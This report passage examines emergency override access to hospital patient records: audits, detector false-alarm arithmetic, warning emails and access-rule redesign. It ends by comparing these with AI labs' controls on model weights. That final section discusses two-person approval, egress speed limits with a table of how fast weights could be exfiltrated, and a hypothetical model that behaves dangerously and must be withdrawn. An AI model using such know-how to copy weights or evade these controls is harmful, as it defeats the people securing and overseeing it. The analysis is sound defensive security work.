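| Tromsø | Quarterly checks, with six patients in a routine check | 45 checks in three years |

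Bergen's procedure relied on the responsible person whom the regulations required trusts to enter in patients' records, but none of the four trusts entered one. In Tromsø, anyone assigned to do a spot check first had to get temporary access to the log.

Staff at Oslo opened records more than 100 million times a year. Reviewing each log entry for one second would take about 27,800 hours, or a year's work for about 16 people. All four trusts told the auditors that their log checks were not suited to finding snooping. St. Olavs said it had found its cases through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered snooping.

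The 100 million figure covers every opened record, and overrides are far fewer. Bergen's monthly review suggests that a trust can check its overrides regularly if it reserves them for rare cases. The review is the one real exception to Riksrevisjonen's finding that no trust systematically checked logs on its own initiative. However, the auditors relied on Bergen's own account of it, and it covered only emergency-right access, not the "actualised" access that staff used for everyday exceptions. The reviewers also had poor evidence, since the system accepted any word or character as a reason.

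The people who could judge an override rarely saw the log of it. St. Olavs argued that only heads of department could really compare the log with what an employee's work required, but central staff held the logs and departments had to request them. None of the 16 departments the auditors tested did so on its own initiative, and most did not know how.

The trusts consequently recorded few breaches. From 2011 to 2013, St. Olavs registered 5 deviations involving the record system, Oslo between 6 and 15, Tromsø 22 and Bergen 159. If staff at Oslo opened 300 million records in those three years and only one opening in a million was improper, there would have been 300 improper openings. Bergen may have had more breaches or better reporting than the other trusts. Three of the four trusts, including Bergen, told their own management that staff under-reported.

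The health minister promised to put the recommendations to the regional health authorities in January 2015. All four trusts were also counting on a joint project to find unusual patterns in the logs statistically, with a final report due in March 2015. Their practice may well have improved since. Riksrevisjonen had a particular reason to press for improvement, because parliament had voted in June 2014 to let hospitals give staff access to records across organisations, which increases the number of people whose use of records needs checking.

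### Australia: clinics that did not know

The agency that runs Australia's national health record gets an automatic notice of every override, but the clinic's own manager does not. *Handling of personal information* (2024), a report by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, describes a 2023 survey of 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override at least once in 2022, according to the record agency's log. Of these, 272 answered at least part of the questionnaire.

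OAIC's headline figure is that 65% of respondents wrongly said their organisation had not used the override in 2022. That is 145 of the 222 who answered the question. Another 50 skipped it, and even if all of them had known about their overrides, the share would still be 53%. Only 37 organisations gave an accurate number of overrides, although the questionnaire asked for just a range, such as 3 to 10.

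Some of this is ordinary forgetting. The survey closed in late August 2023, so a pharmacy that had used the function once in early 2022 had to remember it well over a year later. The person who filled in the form may not have been the one who used the function. But OAIC's point was that a clinic has no working review if it depends on one person's memory.

OAIC also reports that over 63% of respondents chose no reason that matched the legal test for an emergency. This sounds as if nearly two-thirds of organisations misused the override, but the base is wrong for that reading. The figure must include the people who gave no reason at all:

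| Answer about reasons | Respondents |
|---|---|
| "My organisation does not use the emergency access function" | 84 |
| Unsure why the organisation used it | 16 |
| Gave reasons, none of which matched the emergency test | About 72 |
| Gave at least one reason that matched | About 100 |

OAIC publishes the top two rows. The other two are calculated from the 63%, taken as a share of all 272. On that basis, roughly 42% of those who gave a reason gave none that fitted an emergency. The 63% can't be a share of only the 172 who gave a reason, because then 64 people (37%) would have chosen a matching reason, yet 95 chose the most common one alone, a serious threat to a patient who could not consent. OAIC's figures are slightly inconsistent, as elsewhere it puts those unaware of any use at 82 instead of 84.

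Most of these 72 organisations probably misunderstood the rules rather than set out to pry. The most common reason that fell outside the legal test, chosen by 65 respondents, was that the patient had agreed to the access. Such access may be lawful, but it doesn't require the emergency function. Just 14 respondents (5%) gave only unlawful reasons, such as training staff or checking an employee's vaccination status. The answers probably understate improper use, because respondents ticked reasons from a list that included the legal test almost word for word, and the regulator had warned them that their answers could lead to further action.

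At most 35 of the 272 respondents (fewer than 13%) reviewed access logs, and more than half of those that reviewed their records had no schedule for it. Another 28% said they made their own record of each override, but when OAIC compared these records with the agency's log, all but one appeared incomplete. Almost half of the 89 organisations whose written policy covered such record-keeping did not do it. Only 152 of the 272 reported a process to make sure that staff used their own accounts. At the others, even a careful reviewer might question the wrong person.

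Sixteen organisations said they had found actual or possible misuse. The law requires them to report it to the agency, but only six said they had. Five said they had told OAIC, which could confirm only three of those reports.

The agency itself could plausibly ask about every override, since there were 6,557 in 2022, or about 18 a day. General practices and pharmacies made 2,443 of them (37%), although OAIC gives 24%, which is the pharmacies' share alone. OAIC has no power to assess public hospitals in this way, so the survey does not cover the emergency departments, where the function seems most natural.

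### Why most alarms are false

Many hospitals have far more than 18 overrides a day, and software can pick out the suspicious ones for a person to examine. But misuse is probably rare, so most flagged overrides may be justified. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 overrides with 50 cases of misuse, software that flags 90% of the misuse and 5% of the justified overrides would flag about 540, of which 45 would be misuse.

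The detector flags 45 of the 50 cases of misuse. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 justified overrides, which is about 498. The reviewer receives about 543 flags, of which 45, or 8%, are real. In general, if p is the share of overrides that are misuse, s the share of misuse the detector flags, and f the share of justified overrides it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

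Because p is so small, f matters far more than s:

| Detector | Flags | Real misuse among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 543 | 45 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, 5% false alarms | 548 | 50 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 55 | 45 | 82% |

A detector is useful even if only 8% of the overrides it flags are misuse. A privacy officer who checked its 543 flags would find 45 cases of misuse, while checking 543 overrides at random would turn up fewer than three on average. At 15 minutes each, the flags would take about 136 hours to check, and all 10,000 overrides would take 2,500 hours.

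Treating a flag as an accusation is dangerous. Suppose the human reviewer is as accurate as the one in the incentive example, who recognises 80% of unjustified overrides and wrongly rejects 5% of justified ones. She would reject 36 of the 45 flagged overrides that were unjustified and about 25 of the 498 that were justified. About four in ten of the people she found at fault would have done nothing wrong, even after both the flagging and her review.

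The same arithmetic makes good test results less reliable as a guide to real use. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports a best precision of 0.655 for detecting anomalies in simulated logs, meaning that about two in three flags were correct. Precision depends on how much misuse the researchers put into the simulation. The detector in the example above would reach 67% precision on a log where a tenth of accesses were misuse, but only 8% where the share was 0.5%. According to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, tests on real audit logs are rare.

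### Comparing users with their peers

Reviewers can narrow the search by looking for people who use the override differently from their colleagues. Alizadeh, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior analysis in the medical sector*, tried this on a log of overrides from the Academic Medical Center, a large hospital in Amsterdam. They divided users into groups, drew histograms of each user's and each group's behaviour, and measured how far each user's histogram departed from those of their peers.

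Suppose nurses in one group make 70% of their overrides by day, 20% in the evening and 10% at night, while one nurse makes 20% by day, 20% in the evening and 60% at night. A simple measure of the difference is half the sum of the gaps, (50 + 0 + 50) / 2, or 50 percentage points. From the percentages, a reviewer can easily see that the nurse makes an unusually large share of her overrides at night, and that she may simply work nights.

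Experts at the hospital told the researchers that the histograms were easy to understand and helped them investigate suspicious behaviour. This is evidence that reviewers can use the method, but the abstract of *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* doesn't report how many cases of misuse the method found, and the experts' approval is no substitute for that count.

The method has two predictable weaknesses. An employee who opens her neighbour's chart once, among a hundred legitimate overrides, barely changes her histogram, and if a whole ward overrides out of habit, nobody on it stands out. Persistent oddities are easier to spot, such as the Porto users who gave the same reason more than a hundred times, though their overrides may have been entirely justified.

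### Looking for a reason in the hospital's own data

A reviewer can also start from the access and check whether other hospital data explains it. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) treats an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the user. For example, the patient has an appointment, the appointment is with Dr Berg, and Dr Berg opened the chart. The researchers wrote algorithms to find such patterns and could explain over 94% of accesses in a real log from the University of Michigan Health System.

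That result covers accesses in general. Overrides should be harder to explain, because a clinician often needs one when the hospital has not yet recorded her connection with the patient. But some are easy to explain. In Porto, for example, some doctors gave as their reason that they had ordered the test, and the software can look up the order.

An explanation also doesn't show that the access was justified. If an employee's former husband has an appointment with her, the software will find a path from his chart to her no matter how she uses the chart.

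Finland's South Ostrobothnia hospital district built a similar check on care processes. Finnish law expects a record system to confirm that a professional is treating a patient before it shows her the record, but systems often cannot know this in advance. Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi (2015), in *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications*, had software look for the relationship afterwards. It combined the log with referrals, bookings and admissions, and with the shift plan that recorded where each employee was working. If the patient, the professional and the logged event belonged to the same unit or group of units, the software confirmed the relationship. They tested it on logs from two days:

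| Part of the hospital or system | Log entries with no confirmed relationship |
|---|---|
| Non-surgical care | 1.6% |
| Surgical care | 1.9% |
| Psychiatry | 2.5% |
| Emergency care | 3.2% |
| Infection reporting system | 5.1% |
| Radiology system | 7.2% |

The software did worst where staff move around or serve the whole hospital. Ristimäki and colleagues then reviewed each unconfirmed viewing in non-surgical care. About a third involved staff in medical support services, whose work has no fixed link to a ward, and about a quarter were unconfirmed because information about the employee's unit was missing or wrong. They stress that they were not reporting misuse and that the results are not scientifically significant. They also withheld the absolute numbers for security reasons, so readers cannot tell how many entries each percentage covers.

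Our cardiology resident would probably fail this check. The patient who collapsed was in psychiatry, and unless the shift plan records that the resident was on call for the whole hospital, the software has nothing that connects them. A nurse who reads a neighbour's chart out of curiosity would pass if the neighbour were a patient on her ward, because the check also clears snooping that looks like routine care.

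Across all the systems in the Finnish test, about 2.1% of log entries remained unconfirmed. At that rate, a hospital with 100 million record openings a year would have 2.1 million left unconfirmed, and the Michigan method could leave almost 6 million. These methods can make it feasible to review overrides but not, by themselves, every opening.

Stark and colleagues tried their method of sorting accesses on a German university hospital's log of more than 60,000 transactions. The method needs little data and no examples of past misuse to learn from, which helps because few hospitals have a reliable collection of proven cases. They checked the results by hand and had outside experts assess them.

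Combining methods can help a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the 543 flags from the example go through a second check that keeps 90% of the real cases and only 20% of the false alarms. About 140 flags remain, of which 41 are real, so the share of real cases rises from 8% to 29%. In practice, the mistakes are often related. An on-call doctor has unusual hours, no appointment with the patient and a shift plan that places her elsewhere, so each method will flag her.

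A hospital that uses software to review overrides should still check some at random, because otherwise it won't find the misuse that the software misses. IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from Sweden's privacy regulator, recommends combining systematic and random selection and lists accesses where staff overrode a block as one group to check, but it sets no general number. By a common statistical rule, a hospital that checks 300 random overrides and finds none unjustified can be about 95% confident that the true share of unjustified overrides is below 3 in 300, or 1%. Out of 10,000 overrides, up to 100 could still be unjustified.

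### Telling the user the same night

A review won't deter employees who never hear about it. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested the effect of telling employees at once. From January to July 2018, the monitoring system at a large US academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened records of patients they were not treating. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the same night, saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 heard nothing until the trial ended.

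Four of the warned employees (2%) improperly accessed a record again, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group made 326 further improper accesses, 313 of them to the same patient's record as before. Employees apparently returned to a chart that interested them rather than browsing widely.

The difference is too large for chance to explain, but the study has weaknesses. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. The title calls the trial nonrandomised although the text describes random selection, and the methods section contains a sentence about Medicaid costs that evidently belongs to another paper. The trial covered one medical centre and looked at improper access in general, not overrides. It also measured repeats through the same monitoring system, so it would record no repeat for a warned employee who went back using a colleague's login.

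The email worked even though the medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over. This fits the incentive model, since someone who gets an email within hours will think a review is almost certain.

Prompt emails can also reach staff who did nothing wrong. The centre later verified that all the accesses in the trial were breaches, so the study does not show how many innocent people such a system would email. With the detector in the base-rate example, 498 of 543 emails would go to innocent staff. A neutral question, such as "What did you need this chart for?", would take them a minute to answer and would give the reviewer an explanation while the staff still remember it.

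### Showing patients who opened their record

Patients can spot suspicious access to their records because they have information that hospital software lacks. For example, a patient would recognize her former husband's name in the log. At St. Olavs, tips from patients had been among the few things that led to discoveries of improper access.

Patients in Norway have the right to know who has opened their records, as *Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* explains. The *Patient records* page of the national portal, Helsenorge, now lists the hospital employees who have accessed a patient's record. In 2012, Uppsala county in Sweden opened a portal to its 350,000 patients that includes a "log list" of every health professional who has entered the record. *The Record is Our Work Tool!* reports that the portal took 15 years of projects, which met with lawsuits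 and accusations of violating the law on working conditions.

Patients who are given a list of the people who opened their records still have to do the reviewing themselves. After a hospital stay, the list may contain dozens of strangers, such as laboratory staff and billing clerks, and the patient can't tell which of them had a reason to open the record. Patients who are very ill, or who never log in to the portal, won't look at the list.

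Denmark uses treatment relationships to narrow which record accesses need review. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, the health service writes to a patient when a general practitioner or specialist with no recognised treatment relationship has opened the record. It identifies these relationships from hospital admissions, payments to the general practitioner, and referrals to specialists. A bi-annual audit of a random sample supplements the letters. These checks uncover a low number of abuse cases each year, a few serious enough to lead to a sentence.

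The Danish approach uses software to discard routine accesses and leaves patients, who have the most at stake, to judge the rest. It can alarm them needlessly, because a doctor who helped in an emergency may not appear in any of the three sources. Including the doctor's stated reason in the letter would prevent some of this, if the doctor had entered a meaningful reason rather than a single character.

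### Penalties for hospitals and for staff

A hospital saves money by neglecting its access logs and rarely gets complaints about it, but regulators can penalize the neglect. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000 for poor security of its patient records, after dozens of employees had opened a well-known person's record without needing to. The failings included too little checking of who had opened which record.

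Such fines tend to follow scandals about famous patients that the press uncovers. Oslo's half-yearly reviews also concentrated on prominent people. Their records may well attract the most curiosity, but a hospital that checks only those has no way to notice an employee who reads a neighbour's record.

The Australian regulator has been gentler so far. It sent each respondent individual feedback and guidance, and it was still considering further action over possible unauthorised access when it published its report. The survey also prompted several organisations to re-examine their overrides.

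Stark and colleagues note that unlawful access to patient data is a felony in Germany and can lead to prison. In Tromsø, two people lost their jobs and nine received written warnings over the 22 deviations the trust had registered. None of the other three Norwegian trusts had an overview of the outcomes of its cases, and Bergen said it did not want one, preferring to keep such matters in each employee's personnel file. Keeping them there protects the employee's privacy, but colleagues learn little about what happens to people who snoop, and managers can't tell whether similar cases end in similar ways.

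## Changing access rules so that fewer overrides are needed

If a doctor has to use the override every time she reads the result of a test she ordered, the access rule is at fault, and the hospital can change it. Each legitimate reason for an override that the hospital builds into its normal rules leaves fewer overrides to review. But if the hospital widens normal access too far, staff could snoop without an override.

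### From stated reasons to new rules

Røstad and Edsberg found their Norwegian hospital's log too large to audit for misuse, but suggested using it to improve the access rules. Some staff had typed informative reasons, which gave starting points for rules that would meet the same needs without an exception. Røstad and Edsberg also argued that hospitals with more structured and detailed logs could use them to learn how to reduce the need for exceptions.

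A hospital could do this in four steps:

1. It collects several months of overrides, with the stated reason and the user's role.
2. It groups them by cause, such as "the doctor ordered the test" or "the patient arrives tomorrow".
3. It checks a sample from each group against other data, such as test orders, and changes the normal rule for each cause that proves legitimate.
4. It keeps the override for whatever is left, and repeats the exercise as wards and jobs change.

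*Experience-Based Access Management* (Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin, 2011) describes a general framework for this kind of feedback, which compares two models of access. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a website about research grants, defines the "ideal" model as the access that professional, legal and organisational standards would allow, and the "enforced" model as the access that the software actually allows. A third model, "expected", uses access logs and other operational information to represent the differences between them.

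The cardiology resident's case is an example of such a difference. By any professional standard, she should see the collapsed psychiatric patient's medication list, but her access role doesn't allow it. One override could be a fluke, but if on-call cardiologists override the controls on that ward every week, the hospital has good evidence that its rule doesn't account for on-call work.

An access log records what staff do, which may differ from what they should do. If nurses on one ward regularly read their coworkers' medical records, a rule learned from the log alone would permit it. Gunter and colleagues keep the ideal model separate, so a hospital using their framework still has to decide whether a common practice is proper.

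### Two rule changes for Porto

In the Porto log, users claimed to belong to the authorised group in 891 of the 3,071 overrides, and to have requested the patient's test in another 525. Together these claims account for 1,416 overrides, or 46%. The hospital might prevent some of these overrides by correcting its list of authorised users and letting doctors open the results of tests they ordered.

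Ferreira and colleagues did not verify the claims, so the effect depends on how many are true:

| Change to the normal rules | Overrides no longer needed | Overrides left per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Test results open to the doctor who ordered them, all claims true | 525 (17%) | 58 |
| Authorised list corrected, all claims true | 891 (29%) | 50 |
| Both changes, half of the claims true | 708 (23%) | 54 |
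| Both changes, all claims true | 1,416 (46%) | 38 |

If all the claims were true, 55% of opened reports would fall under normal access instead of 16%.

The 46% could also be too low, because some users may have chosen "urgency" when they had another reason. The user who chose it most often, 134 times, typed their own reason only twice, once for a clotting study and once to say they had requested the test. Some of their "urgent" overrides may therefore have been for tests they had requested.

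Some of the work would be quick. One person claimed to belong to the authorised group in 131 overrides, 4% of the total, so a single decision about that person's membership would settle them all.

How the hospital widens access also matters. Another heavy user, who nearly always claimed to have requested the test, made 126 overrides. Adding this person to the authorised group would give them access to all 7,774 genetic reports, about 62 times as many as they could have opened with those overrides. A rule tied to test orders would give them access only to the reports they had a reason to read.

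The law may stand in the way of both changes. Portuguese law reserves the results of a clotting test for genetics specialists, and the doctor who orders the test may not count as one. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how hospitals work. The override already lets this doctor read the report, so the restriction protects the patient very little. Even so, the hospital may need a change in the law before it can treat her access as normal.

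Ferreira and colleagues recommend that the hospital review its policy with its board and ethics committee. They report no rule change, so the figures in the table are projections.

### What happened at Sørlandet

In October 2012, Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, moved from ordinary role-based access to the decision-based access that Norway's national standard calls for. The software now opens a chart automatically if, for example, the patient is staying on the user's ward or is on the operating list. Otherwise, the user has to choose a reason.

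*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, had compared the two kinds of access by simulating two scenarios in a fictional setting. It concluded that the change would probably make the logs easier to audit and save staff considerable time. At Sørlandet, Hystad found 33,577 overrides in August and September 2013, about 550 a day among some 6,600 users. He has no count from before the change, so the number may have fallen a great deal or not at all. But with that many overrides, the new rules still left out a lot of ordinary work.

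The last column of this table suggests how the trust might grant the same access without an override. Hystad gives the reasons and counts but did not test these changes:

| Stated reason | Overrides | Share | Possible normal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% | Access to a defined list of charts for each assigned check |
| Request from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% | Access once staff register the request |
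| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% | Longer access after treatment for staff who finish the paperwork |
| Documents for authorities, courts or insurers | 4,375 | 13% | Access once staff register the letter |
| Request from the patient or relatives | 3,603 | 11% | Access once staff register the request |
| Expected patient, outside test result, or visit to another department | 3,316 | 10% | Access linked to the notice, result or request |
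| Research, patient's own access, or IT work | 495 | 1% | Separate permissions for each |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 | 1% | None, because this is what the override is for |

Most of these reasons describe office work. Over the two months, secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each and administrative officers averaged 43. Together, these two groups made about half of all overrides, while doctors made about 16%. Redesigning access rules only for doctors at the bedside would therefore miss most overrides.

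Registering a request also takes time, and staff might find it as tiresome as the override. The change is worthwhile where the information is already recorded, as when someone has assigned an incoming test result to a doctor. A secretary who must log a phone call before opening a chart still has to enter a reason, just on a different screen.

### When the reasons don't reach the people who write the rules

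The method depends on users giving their true reasons, which the menu at Sørlandet made hard. Hystad asked a panel of users to list the main problems with access control and then rank them. The two ranked highest were that the software granted automatic access in too few situations and that the menu lacked options matching users' real reasons. The panel agreed only weakly on the order, but these answers fit the override counts.

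The trust's system administrators had the authority to order new menu options from the supplier. But a separate panel of administrators did not rank missing options among their main problems, and Hystad infers that users' complaints were not reaching them. Users who lacked a suitable option had to pick a wrong one, and these wrong entries would mislead anyone who later tried to write access rules from the log.

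Longer menus of override reasons help only if staff read them. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo in which a third of the staff who overrode most often did not consciously choose a reason. The users at Sørlandet also suggested a single standard reason for every chart they opened, which would save clicks but make the stated reasons worthless as data.

Hospitals therefore need to check a sample of the claims before they change a rule. Ferreira and colleagues propose focus groups with users and say that such studies should not be used to punish people. This is sensible because a user who expects a penalty for saying "I often need this for paperwork" will choose "urgency" instead.

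### Does wider normal access invite snooping?

Norwegian regulators had already found normal access too wide in Bergen in 2008. Hystad reports that the data protection authority found faults in access control at every hospital trust it inspected between 2005 and 2009. In the Oslo survey of 264 staff, 13.6% admitted reading patient information without a professional reason.

Sørlandet shows how the feedback method can go wrong. The trust gave wider access than it had first wanted, partly because the software could not follow every care process and partly because staff found frequent overrides cumbersome. Complaints that overrides are tedious are not evidence that the access they provide is justified.

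Review would also get weaker. Hystad reports that hospitals often check only the override logs because the full access log is too large. Reviewers at those hospitals would never look at an access that no longer required an override.

A new access rule can be narrow. If the software confirms that a doctor ordered a test before showing her the result, it does the check a reviewer would otherwise do months later, and does it more reliably than someone reading the word "urgency" given as the reason for an override. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, Røstad's thesis, also concludes that access should follow care processes, and suggests ways to use the information hospitals already have about those processes.

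Users at Sørlandet reported that when a psychiatric ward refers a patient to a medical ward, the medical staff can open the referral but not the psychiatric document attached to it. Staff get round this by sending the document separately to the receiving team. Hystad notes that giving medical wards general access to psychiatric documents would solve the problem but reduce privacy. He prefers a rule that opens only the documents attached to the referral.

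Logging is a weaker justification for wide access, because it is doubtful that a log deters misuse where hardly anyone reads it. According to the data protection authority, hospitals argued that the log deters misuse however wide the access is, and that mapping what each employee needs would take too much work. Logging also affects honest staff. In the survey of 395 health workers by Andresen and Aasland, 5.1% said that they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would record it.

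Overrides make the mapping easier because each one shows where a rule may be too tight. But they never show where a rule is too loose, because staff only use an override when a rule blocks them. A hospital that relied on overrides alone would only add access, and after some years its staff could open almost everything. To prevent this, it should also use the access log to find and withdraw permissions that staff rarely use.

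Narrow rules would therefore make it easier to protect privacy. At Sørlandet, reviewing the 180 emergency overrides at 15 minutes each would take 45 hours. Reviewing the other 33,397 would take about 8,350 hours, so in practice nobody would read most of them. Widening roles to reduce complaints doesn't have this advantage, and the regulators' objection to it still applies.

The hospital could also make the remaining overrides narrower. Sørlandet's users asked to choose what they would see when they overrode a block. A clinician who only needed to know a patient's medicines could then open just the medication list. Hystad warns that this would take considerable work to set up.

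### Full permissions for one action

An intern may have to order something at night that her role does not allow, and better rules for reading records do not help her. Hassidim and colleagues propose giving every role an option that grants maximal privileges for a single action. The system would inform the senior physician or the security officer whenever someone used it. Junior staff could then make urgent, lifesaving decisions without borrowing a password, and their seniors would supervise them afterwards.

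Unlike a borrowed password, the option would put the intern's own name in the log, and the permission would end once the action was done. The notice would also go to somebody who may know the patient. Over time, the hospital could learn from the notices which tasks juniors regularly do without permission, and add the suitable ones to their role.

The number of notices might be manageable. Sørlandet's 278 doctors in specialist training averaged seven overrides each in two months. If they used the new option as often, the trust's 452 senior doctors would receive an average of about four notices each in that time. The notices would not be spread evenly, though, and a senior doctor on call could get several in one night.

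Hassidim and colleagues did not test their proposal, and it has two important gaps. It helps only people who already have an account, but students and interns in the Israeli survey cited a missing account even more often than narrow permissions. "Maximal privileges" would also let a student order a dangerous drug, and the senior doctor would hear about it only after the order had gone through. A safer version would let people in each role take only the actions the hospital considers them competent to perform, and would require a senior doctor's agreement before the riskiest ones.

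### Fewer prompts on employees' charts

Hospitals could also follow the AMA's advice and keep the privacy prompt only for employees who request it. In *Myth or fact?*, an article for the association's news service, Henry (2025) adds that hospitals should look for safeguards that do not create unnecessary work, and consider state law and federal restrictions on records about substance use. The AMA still considers the prompt useful when people outside the hospital, such as staff in another emergency department, open sensitive information.

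Henry does not measure the time saved either. Suppose that employees' charts trigger 1,000 prompts a month, that each takes 20 seconds, and that one employee in ten asks to keep the prompt. If those employees need care as often as the others, the change removes 900 prompts and saves five hours a month across the hospital. That is a small gain unless prompts are much more common or slower than assumed here.

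Employees who did not ask for the prompt in time are left without it. A nurse brought in by ambulance after an overdose has good reason to want the prompt, but she cannot fill in a form. Hospitals could avoid much of this problem by asking all employees whether they want the prompt when they join, instead of waiting for requests.

A hospital that removes the prompts could instead email staff the same night they open a chart without a known reason. These emails have much better evidence, since employees warned in the US trial rarely snooped again. But the trial measured repeated snooping, not the number of overrides. The rule changes, the one-action privilege and the removal of prompts are still proposals, with no before-and-after evidence. A hospital that tries one of them should first count its overrides by reason for several months, a baseline that Sørlandet's figures lack.

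## Emergency access to model weights at AI labs

Hospitals have emergency overrides so that doctors can read patient records, but it is doubtful that anyone would need to read an AI model's weights in an emergency. Labs also have strong reasons to restrict access to the weights. RAND, a US research institute, wrote in its 2024 report on securing weights that stealing them would give an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Labs filter dangerous requests and answers on their own servers, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without those filters.

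### How labs restrict access to weights

OpenAI described an early version of these restrictions in its 2024 *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to OpenAI, a service called AccessManager sends each access request to the people a policy authorises to approve it. Staff need approval from more than one person to reach storage that holds weights, and the permission expires after a set time unless they renew it.

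Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave more detail in May 2025. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure, an employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to copy than a password.
2. She states why she needs access.
3. A second person authorises the request when she makes it.
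4. Her permission ends automatically after a limited period.

The steps resemble a hospital override, except that a second person must approve access before the file opens instead of reviewing it weeks later. Anthropic uses two-person approval so that an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The file is very large, so a slow connection gives the security team time to notice a theft and block it. The time needed to steal the file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte", and labs have good reason not to publish their speed limits. This table therefore assumes a 2-terabyte file and invented speeds. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of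 its size, with some loss of model quality.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 56 hours | 14 hours |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 83 minutes |
| 1,000 megabytes per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 megabytes per second | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |

An emergency override that lifted the limit on copying speed would remove most of the time available to stop the copying. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to lower them over time.

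The February 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, including two-person approval and the speed limits. Staff can reach the weights only from approved devices and network locations, and those with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Other controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's secure area. The next report, from August 2026, has the same list, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists fewer measures for the weights of unreleased models, namely encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging.

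These documents do not include the number of people who can access the weights. Anthropic's security standard mentions insiders with "persistent access" to the systems that process weights, so some staff may have standing access. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was reducing standing privileges in its research systems.

A lab's own staff are only some of the people with access to its model weights. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. It requires partners to have equivalent controls, but *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, disputes that the company's protections are as strong as its policy promises. Far fewer people probably have access than in a hospital, where thousands of staff need records every day,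 but this is an inference.

### No published rule for emergencies

No lab appears to have published a rule for emergency access to weights, or a count of how often staff have used such access. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Its summary of the plans covers detection, investigation and reporting but does not mention access to weights.

Labs may still have a rule for emergency access to weights. Anthropic cited public safety when it redacted part of its February note on two-person approval, and describing an emergency route would help an attacker. Exceptions of some kind do exist, since Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps in 2025, but it didn't say how many there were or whether any concerned the weights.

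Google has written more openly about a related problem, its engineers' access to running services. It says that permanent membership in powerful roles makes mistakes and abuse more likely, but that removing all access "might not be a viable strategy" because engineers have to maintain the services. Its tools can require an approver and a justification for each request. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* adds a control on software changes that stops an employee acting alone from reaching user data. Google says this works whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by mistake.

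Google's engineers also want to remove direct human access to running systems. In a chapter on least privilege, the principle that people should have only the access their task requires, Google describes tools that make "predictable and controlled changes" on an engineer's behalf. A lab could use similar tools for weights, so that an engineer could order a repair without being able to open or copy the file. Google's practice shows that a very large company can work this way, but it concerns running services and user data, and thieves want weights for different reasons.

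### What each emergency requires

In a cardiac arrest, the doctor needs the information in the record. The emergencies a lab might face with its weights are different. The answers in this table are inferences from the tasks themselves, since labs have not published such a list:

| Emergency | What has to happen quickly | Must a person read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops working because the copy on the servers is damaged | Software restores a stored copy and checks it | No |
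| Someone may be stealing the weights | Staff cut connections, cancel logins and read the access log | No |
| A model behaves dangerously and the lab wants to withdraw it | Staff stop serving it and lock the remaining copies | No |
| A data centre is about to flood or lose power | Software moves an encrypted copy to another approved site | No |
| The approval system fails | Staff restore the approval system | No, unless another emergency happens at the same time |
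| Researchers must find out at once why a model misbehaves | Software analyses the weights inside the secure area | Possibly, but results may be enough |

In the first case, the software can check the restored copy with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents, which changes if any part of the file does. In the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that it has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It built the prototype to protect the integrity of its models' output, but a similar check could confirm a repair without anyone opening the file.

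A suspected theft is harder to handle if investigators find a file online that might be the stolen weights. A matching fingerprint would confirm that it is, but a thief can change the fingerprint by altering a single number. If the fingerprints don't match, the lab would need software that measures how similar the two files are. The lab could bring the suspicious file into the secure area and release only the similarity score.

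Moving the weights is the most dangerous task in the table because it looks just like theft. Someone who can choose the destination in an emergency could send the weights to their own server. The lab should therefore fix the list of destinations in advance and send the encryption key separately.

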